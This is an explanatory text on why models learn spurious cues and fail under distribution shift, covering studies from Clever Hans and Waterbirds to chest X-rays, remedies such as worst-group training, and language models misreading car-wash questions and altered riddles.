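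Test accuracy can be a very poor guide to accuracy on inputs from elsewhere. Among models with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so the ordinary test was almost no help in choosing between them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better test results do worse on inputs from elsewhere.

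The evidence from newer models is mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy under shifts, but that their higher ordinary accuracy explained the advantage, as the line would predict. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, found a large exception among 194 models that match images with descriptions. One of their tests pastes cars onto urban or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so that both the background and the object can suggest the wrong type of car. Three models with 83 to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the hardest combination.

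### Does broader training remove the shift?

Large models learn from so much data that their training distribution now includes many inputs that were once unfamiliar, which reduces the shift for those inputs. The results of Sarridis and colleagues fit this explanation. The number of parameters, or adjustable connections, correlated at 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with accuracy on the hardest car images. The amount of training data correlated at 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. Models trained on carefully filtered data also did better on the car images than models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data. These comparisons are mostly correlations between models that differ in several ways, but they suggest that training data matters more than model size for accuracy on these car images.

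Models trained on broad data still lose performance on unfamiliar inputs. EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, took eight models pretrained on satellite data and tested them on data from regions, sensors and periods they had not seen. They lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), and pretraining on satellite data made them no more robust than pretraining on ordinary photos. *Beyond Accuracy* also ran its own tests, which degraded images in 15 ways, and found that models pretrained on satellite data were also more overconfident.

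In tabular data, the loss in performance can be small. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that predictions about lead in children got clearly worse when socioeconomic conditions changed, but predictions about voting were about as good in new regions. The largest average drop, for models pretrained on real tables, was about 0.019 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

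For language models, users can cause the shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on real requests from one period, group of users or region. They then compared each model's answers to requests from another setting with those of a model trained on requests from that setting. Across 192 such comparisons, the model trained elsewhere gave the worse answer 73% of the time on average, and 88% of the time when the user group changed.

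A loss rate of 73% means that GPT-4o judged the model's answer to be the worse of two in 73% of comparisons, not that 73% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o may have preferred a familiar style as well as a correct reading of the request. The three models tested had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest models, so the result is most relevant to small models that companies adapt for a particular group of customers.

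The evidence suggests that broader training moves the problem to rarer inputs but does not remove it. This shift is hard to measure for the strongest models because their developers rarely publish the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

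Large models can handle a concept shift in one new way, by reading a description of it. If Omar tells an assistant that he considers newsletters spam, his preference becomes part of the input. The same newsletter then no longer produces identical inputs for the two mailboxes, so a model that reads the instruction properly can classify it correctly in both.

### Predicting errors from the cues a model uses

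Models with similar test scores can have very different errors after a shift if they rely on different cues. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured this reliance and used it to choose among vision-language models for a new set of images. Their method, from October 2026, gives each model a score:

score = error on familiar images + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of new questions on which that cue misleads)

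The models are asked whether an object is in a picture. One cue is the rest of the scene, because a keyboard and a monitor suggest a mouse. To measure reliance on this cue, Mohammad and Younis digitally erased an object from labelled pictures, left its usual companions in place and asked whether the object was there. They then subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture from the error rate for the erased one, to separate the effect of the scene from general mistakes and editing flaws. Each model's score is a sum over cues, and the model with the lowest score is the one to use.

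A separate detector estimates how often the cue misleads in the new images. Its raw alarm rate would be wrong for the reason given in the base-rate example, so the basic version of the method corrects it with the same formula. The candidate models don't need to run on the new images.

Suppose model A has a 5% error rate on familiar images and model B has an 8% error rate. When the scene is misleading, A's error rate rises by 40 percentage points and B's by only 10. If the scene is misleading in 2% of the new questions, A has the lower overall error rate, 5.8% against 8.2%. If it is misleading in half of them, B has the lower rate, 13% against 25%.

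On 29 of 87 test sets, the method chose a different model from the one with the fewest errors on familiar images, and its choice made fewer errors on 27 of those 29. Mohammad and Younis then fixed their predictions before testing them on new images, where about 80% of the questions were misleading. On two image collections, the chosen model's error was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the fewest errors on familiar images. Contrary to their prediction, the method brought no clear gain on a third collection, COCO. Nearly all the models could answer the misleading questions there, so reliance on the cue made little difference.

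The method did especially well on pictures with pasted text denying that a visible object was there. Models misled by the text remained confident, and choosing a model by its confidence led to error rates more than 40 percentage points above the best available model's. The method stayed within 3 points of the best.

The new method still needs correct answers from the new setting, because measuring the detector's error rates took 650 to 1,200 labelled examples. With 650 labelled examples like those in the test, checking which model made the fewest mistakes worked almost as well on the two collections where the new method succeeded. On COCO, this check worked better than the new method with as few as 100 examples. The new method's advantage is that one labelled set can be reused for many test sets from the same collection, however common misleading questions are in them. So far it has worked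 only for questions about whether an object is present, and it cannot predict errors caused by a cue nobody has thought to measure.

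## Why do models learn the wrong cue?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans appeared to count, calculate and read, tapping out his answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), traced the right answers to movements that the questioners made without knowing it. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Anyone who knew these signs could make him tap any number.

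To check that Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been less clear because Hans kept trying to see around them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted such trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing. That would raise Hans's accuracy without sight from 24% to about 53%, and make it look as if he didn't need the questioner's head movements.

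Hans's rule worked for any question whose answer the questioner knew, and it was much easier to learn than arithmetic. Machine learning researchers still use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from a spurious cue.

### How training selects a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds using 100 photos. In 95 of them, the bird appears against its usual background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. In the other 5, the backgrounds are swapped. The model could classify the birds by background or by shape. Shape is harder to judge and gives the right answer 92% of the time on any background.

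| Photos | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 100% right | 92% right |
| Swapped background | 0% right | 92% right |
| All 100 training photos | 95% right | 92% right |
| New photos, half of them swapped | 50% right | 92% right |

Ordinary training lowers the average error, so it favours the background rule. A test on more photos of the same kind would also favour it, again by about 95% to 92%. A shortcut scores better whenever its cue fails less often than the proper rule does. Here the background rule fails on 5% of the photos and the shape rule on 8%, so the shape rule would score higher if 9 of the 100 photos had swapped backgrounds.

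A real network adjusts its connections a little at a time rather than choosing between two finished rules, and it soon removes most of its error by using the background. After that, only the few swapped photos still push the network to change. A large network can memorise those photos. It then gets every training photo right without having learned to rely on shape, and it still fails on new swapped photos.

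In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of lakes, oceans and forests. They placed 95% of the training birds on their usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard image network of the time learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training. Its accuracy on the combination it handled worst, known as worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%.

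### Where the cues come from

Cues often enter the data through the way people collect it. Photographers find ducks on water, and a hospital that specialises in a disease supplies most of the scans that show it. Other cues arise by chance in a small sample. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) drew 1,000 tissue images from a larger collection, and the few images partly covered by a black bar all happened to show healthy tissue. Language models can similarly pick up cues in a sentence's form, and an agent can learn a goal from a feature that happened to coincide with success.

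How strongly a network relies on a cue depends on both how closely the cue correlates with the answer and how easy it is to learn compared with the proper feature. Delzer and Bender trained the same kind of network on several tasks in which the cue matched the answer 98% of the time. When the cue was the brightness of the background, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 1.8%. When the cue was a person's gender in a task about hair colour, it was 38.2%. Gender is harder to extract from an image because it involves many smaller features, such as beards and make-up. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only rough.

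Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often an easy cue matched the correct answer. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to recognise, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a car or a truck. The correct answer depended only on the bottom half. When the digit matched the answer in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. When it matched in 99% or 95% of them, the network learned the harder feature well. A few exceptions can therefore make a large difference, provided the network cannot fit them by memorisation alone.

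### When the data cannot decide

If the digit always matches the answer, a rule based on the digit and a rule based on the car both get a perfect training score. Training is then underdetermined, and collecting more images of the same kind does not help, because they would fit both rules too. Which rule the network learns depends on something other than the data, such as how easy each rule is to learn or the random numbers from which training starts.

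In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. The networks' ordinary test scores were almost identical, but their accuracy varied far more on images with blur, changed contrast or other damage. The researchers found similar differences in medical and language models. Such differences can be large, as with the tumour detectors that scored alike at familiar hospitals but very differently at a new one, although those detectors differed in more than their random numbers.

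Retraining a model can therefore change its behaviour in use without changing its test score, because rules that give the same answers on the test images get the same score.

### Hospitals as a cue

Two studies of chest X-rays made the problem widely known in medicine. Both are now dated, because their networks were small and developers now train models on far more varied data. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The hospital was therefore a strong cue for pneumonia, and a network could identify it from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

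Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They measured how often it rated an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, where ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Its score fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

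In the Indiana test, knowing the hospital could not help, because all the X-rays came from the same source. The network still scored 0.815, well above guessing, so it must have learned some real signs of pneumonia. It probably used both these signs and the hospitals' metal tokens, and both raised its score on the ordinary test. Ye and colleagues, like many later writers, overstate the finding when they summarise it as networks relying on the tokens instead of learning the disease.

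In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays. Developers of such systems had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections could serve as a cue. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections, but lost roughly half their advantage over guessing on images from other hospitals. The cues they relied on included text markers near the edges of the images.

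Delzer and Bender recreated the situation in 2026 with slides of breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. They chose the slides so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. Their network classified 99.0% of held-back slides correctly, but these contained the same correlation. On a test with equal numbers from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it was right on 55.3%. The network was small and the correlation deliberately extreme, so these figures do not indicate how current medical products perform, but they show that a nearly useless model can pass an ordinary check.

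### Cues that people cannot see

Some predictive features are invisible to people, which may explain adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed very slightly to make a model get them wrong. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on this dataset classified unaltered images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in normal photos. In a reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one, so at least some adversarial examples result from errors in a particular network rather than from predictive features. The two results are compatible, because Ilyas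 and colleagues had claimed only that such features exist. These features are spurious cues if the model is supposed to recognise what people mean by a cat, but not if it only has to predict the labels of new photos from the same source.

### Training for the worst group

If developers know the cue, they can change what training rewards. They first divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of answer and cue, such as waterbirds on land. Let L_g be the average loss on group g, and s_g that group's share of the training data. The two kinds of training then have different goals:

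Ordinary training: minimise Σ s_g × L_g

Worst-group training: minimise the largest L_g

In the worked example, the background rule has the lower average error, 5% against 8%. But its error on the swapped photos is 100%, while the shape rule's error is 8% in both groups. Worst-group training therefore favours the shape rule.

The method of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight q_g and updates the weights throughout training:

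q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

The number η controls how fast the weights change. Groups with a high loss gain weight, so their examples have more influence on the network's connections.

Like importance weighting, worst-group training has little effect on a network that can memorise every training example. On photos of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both worst-group and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalising large connection strengths or by ending training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on the same task was 86.7% after worst-group training and 37.8% after ordinary training.

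Their final comparison also included a simpler method that samples every group equally often:

| Task | Spurious cue | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

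The figures are worst-group accuracies. Equal sampling produced most of the improvement on the two image tasks, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentence task. Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, because the cue had helped on the majority examples.

Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding this term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

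Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example, so developers must know the cue and record it thousands of times. But the label can be imprecise. In one test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added labels for four irrelevant features, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, lower than with the exact cue but about twice as high as with ordinary training.

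### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned the right feature and still give too much weight to the wrong one. Its last layer combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them with the usual mix of backgrounds and with the birds on plain grey:

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, on grey |
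|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. It had learned information about the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. This matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard tests. For large networks trained on ImageNet, the retraining took only minutes on a single graphics processor.

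The networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many photos of birds, so some of their knowledge of birds probably came from there. But the experiments with digits and harder images used networks without this pretraining, and these had usually learned the harder feature too. The main exception was the car-and-truck task when the digit matched the answer in every training image. Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network has not learned. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that some features also disappear before the last layer, and that retraining a classifier on features from all the layers improved worst-group accuracy.

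A low worst-group score does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut, because unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds can also cause errors. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on images with backgrounds was 75.2%, barely above that of the network trained with the 95% correlation.

This method requires fewer labels than worst-group training, because developers only have to label the cue in the small balanced set. That set should consist of images the network has not trained on.

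### Adding examples that break the cue

Developers can also weaken the correlation by including training examples that conflict with it. In the Waterbirds experiment, the first few such examples helped the most. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 73.8% when the share of birds on the wrong background went from 0 to 5%, and to 91.9% when the share reached 50%.

To collect such examples, developers have to know which cue is misleading the model and then find cases where that cue doesn't match the usual label. Photos of cows on beaches are easy to find or make. For the pneumonia networks, hospitals would have had to supply many more X-rays of healthy patients from Mount Sinai and of sick patients from the National Institutes of Health. For rare diseases, few such cases exist.

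A newer method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates counterexamples without anyone having to name the cue beforehand. An image generator changes a training image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. Suppose the network's answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became darker, while the face stayed the same. The teacher would still say "not smiling", and the image goes into the training data with that label, as a counterexample to whatever cue the network was using.

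### How the remedies do with little data

Many published tests of these remedies are generous, with hundreds of conflicting examples for training and a balanced set for choosing the best version of a model. Delzer and Bender tested five remedies under harder conditions. For eight of their nine datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 for choosing between versions, and each conflicting group had only 8 images in the first set and 2 in the second. The ninth, a medical dataset about ovarian follicles, was larger and less unbalanced. Averaging their results over all nine gives:

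| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65% | 22% |
| Retraining the last layer | 69% | 36% |
| Worst-group training | 71% | 48% |
| Removing the cue from the internal representation | 75% | 48% |
| Penalising sensitivity to the cue | 79% | 61% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84% | 63% |

The methods in the fourth and fifth rows both compare the network's internal numbers for images with and without the cue to find a direction that represents the cue. One method then erases differences along that direction, and the other trains the network to respond less to them.

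The ranking depends a good deal on the set-up. Delzer and Bender had no separate data for retraining the last layer, so they reused training images. The networks had usually memorised these images and made almost no mistakes on them, so retraining had very little to correct. The network for the follicle images still made mistakes on the 93 examples per group, and retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%, more than any other method. Delzer and Bender also applied worst-group training to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start.

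The winning method had the advantage of a teacher model trained on balanced data, which the developers in this scenario don't have. An expert could replace the teacher model, but would have to judge several altered versions of every image. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. The method failed on one version of the cancer slides, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because telling whether an altered slide is realistic takes expertise in tissue images.

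Choosing the final model was a problem for nearly all the methods. If a group has only two images, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can look perfect by luck, especially if a developer tries many settings. Labelling the groups automatically was also unreliable. The tool Delzer and Bender used, which sorts images by the parts that influenced the network, produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. On some of the cancer slides, it picked out the accidental black bar rather than the colour difference between hospitals.

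### Larger models and better data

Developers who don't know which cue is misleading can still hope that a larger model, or a larger and more varied dataset, will reduce reliance on shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues audited 194 vision-language models. On images of cars, where the background and a nearby object can both mislead, worst-group accuracy rose with the amount of training data but hardly with model size.

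To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared models that had the same training data, image resolution and general design. In 26 comparisons, the larger model was on average 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, and it was better in all but one. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points on hair colour and 4.2 points on cars. The car results were erratic, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one series of three models, worst-group accuracy on cars went from 48% to 27% and then to 56% as size increased. Guessing between the two types of car would score 50%, so the cues were leading the middle model to the wrong answer in its worst group.

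Model size seems to help so little because larger models get better mainly at using context, which helps only if the context is right. In images where the background and the object both fit the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52, but it was only 0.16 where both pointed to the wrong type. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. The pattern may not extend to much larger models that can reason about a picture before they answer, because the audit covered only models that match images with short descriptions, the largest of which had 3.6 billion parameters.

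The evidence on data quality is less consistent. Sarridis and colleagues highlight a 25-point gap on the car task between models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images (79%) and models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size (54%). They attribute the gap to curation alone, but these are averages over models with different designs, and the makers of the filtered collection had also enriched it in other ways. Sarridis and colleagues also report results for another pair of datasets, of about a billion images each, one of which is a filtered selection from the same source as the other. Models trained on the filtered data did far better on hair colour, with a worst-group accuracy of 81% against 53%, but on the cars both groups averaged 62%. A filter that keeps images whose captions fit them well will remove many bad examples, but it does not specifically select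 for rare images such as a pickup truck in a city street.

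## Why do language models answer a familiar question instead of the one asked?

Language models also learn cues that usually go with the right answer. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a place 50 metres away, the best answer is nearly always to walk. In February 2026, a question where that cue fails spread on social media: should someone who wants their car washed walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

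The question includes the purpose of the trip, so it contains all the information needed to answer it. The models respond as if they had been asked the more common question of how best to travel a short distance.

### How much the hidden requirement counts

Li and colleagues measured how the distance and the hidden requirement each affect the answer. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let researchers see the probability of every possible next word. After the question they added "Final:" and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". This gives a score for each distance d:

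s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means walking is the model's more likely answer. A score of 3, for example, means odds of about 20 to 1 for walking, because e³ is about 20.

They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, the right answer depends on the distance. For the car wash it is always to drive, so a model that took the car into account would score below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

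s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee − δ

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for the car wash at 10 m | First tested distance at which it would drive to coffee | First tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

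At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gives odds of about 4,400 to 1 for walking to the coffee shop and 134 to 1 for walking to the car wash. The purpose of the trip cuts the odds by a factor of 33, but the short distance still outweighs it.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving for all six wordings of the car-wash question, but its score also changed with distance. It answered correctly because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it choose driving. The requirement lowered its score by 2.5 on average, compared with 10.1 for Qwen3-4B, which got all six wordings wrong. The two shifts are not strictly comparable because Qwen3-4B's scores cover a wider range.

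The shift is only approximately constant. For Qwen3-4B, it is 13.9 at 10 metres, well above that model's average. The method also forced the models to choose without first writing out any reasoning.

### Scoring both versions of a question

A model can output "drive" without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. A tester can check for this with a paired test, removing that requirement to see whether the answer changes. For example, the second version of the question could be about someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash and can therefore walk there.

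Li and colleagues put together 100 such pairs of everyday questions, whose two versions usually differ by only a word or two. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in each version and that action differed between the two.

Let p_A be how often a model picks the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving, when the requirement applies. Let p_R be how often it picks the same action when the requirement is absent. Selectivity is the difference between them, and the balanced score is the average accuracy on the two versions:

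S = p_A − p_R

balanced score = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 has p_A = 0.92 and p_R = 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced score is 1.61 / 2 = 0.805.

Accuracy on the trick questions alone is p_A, which would make GPT-5.4 look 92% accurate. A model that always recommended driving would get 100% on the car-wash question, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced score 0.5, no better than guessing. In general, accuracy on the trick questions exceeds the balanced score by:

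p_A − balanced score = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The first term in the brackets is how often a model applies an absent requirement, and the second is how often it misses a real one. Testing only the trick questions flatters any model that makes the first error more often than the second. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 did so. Five of the results were:

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
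|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that weren't there often enough to rank fourth among the ten models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

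Missed requirements were concentrated in questions like the original one, where some object has to be at the destination. On the 16 pairs of this kind, GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time when the requirement applied, although it was almost never wrong on the other 84 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these trick questions right, but online discussions of the car-wash question may have entered their training data and helped them. Models applied absent requirements about equally often on every kind of question.

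Some models could use the requirement once the question stated it. Stating, for example, that a couch was too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than adding an equally long clause about the couch's colour. The gain for GPT-5.4 was about 7 points.

### Do better prompts help?

A model that goes straight from the distance to an answer might do better if it has to state the purpose of the trip first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials per prompt and a car wash 100 metres away. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. With a short prompt to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the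 other three.

Extra facts helped less than the four steps did. When Jo replaced the steps with a profile of the user that included the car's location, in the driveway at home, accuracy was 30%.

The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials with the short prompt. Jo then used the prompt of an interview-coaching product, which contains the same four steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

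Jo attributes the fall to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so reasoning that comes after an answer cannot improve that answer.

Both studies are small and test a single question. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which could have confused it in other ways. Jo did not give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so some of its perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than the four steps. Neither study checked whether the steps also make a model recommend driving when nobody needs the car.

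Li and colleagues checked for this on their 100 pairs. They tried three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's p_A almost unchanged but raised its p_R by 0.05, which made it less selective.

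A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31 but hardly changed its p_A. A test with only trick questions would not have detected this damage.

Such prompts may still help despite the weak results. On an earlier and looser set of 500 questions, listing conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. The model improved both with and without the requirement. The two tests differ in wording, answer format and grading, so it is unclear why their results differ. In the test with 100 pairs, the models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply. A model that does not reason before replying would therefore choose before listing the conditions, and Jo blames that order for the failures.

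Automatic graders can also favor the familiar answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade replies and gave it a description of the original requirement. For questions without that requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies correctly.

### Riddles without a trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday, there is no puzzle, because Monday is the next day. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who each answered six questions.

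| | Correct on riddles | Correct on look-alikes | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

When models gave a wrong answer to a question that only looked like a riddle, they had treated it as a trick question in 91% of cases, whereas people more often made the opposite mistake of taking a real riddle literally. The scoring accepted unexpected answers that made sense, such as that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday.

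The last column comes from a memorisation test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could reproduce more riddles also solved more of them. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to answer the look-alike correctly. This suggests that the models were often recalling the original riddle's answer.

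However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered far more look-alikes correctly, so a model can have memorised a riddle and still answer a changed version correctly. On average, the models looked for a trick in 83% of the riddles and 50% of the look-alikes. The changed words therefore had a considerable effect, but often not enough to determine the answer, much like the purpose of the trip in the car-wash question. Given this effect, Fascendini and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models don't evaluate the content of a problem.

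Logic puzzles produce similar errors. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 59.7% of the altered versions. In one altered puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle all walk clockwise, so they cannot collide head-on. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave the probability of a collision as 3/4, which is correct when each ant picks its direction at random.

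### Sentence form as a cue

A question can also seem familiar because of its grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models connect a topic with a sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern.

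They then tested the models with the usual pattern for each type of fact and with patterns belonging to other types. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, accuracy was:

| Wording | Usual pattern for the fact | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
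| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 84% | 50% |

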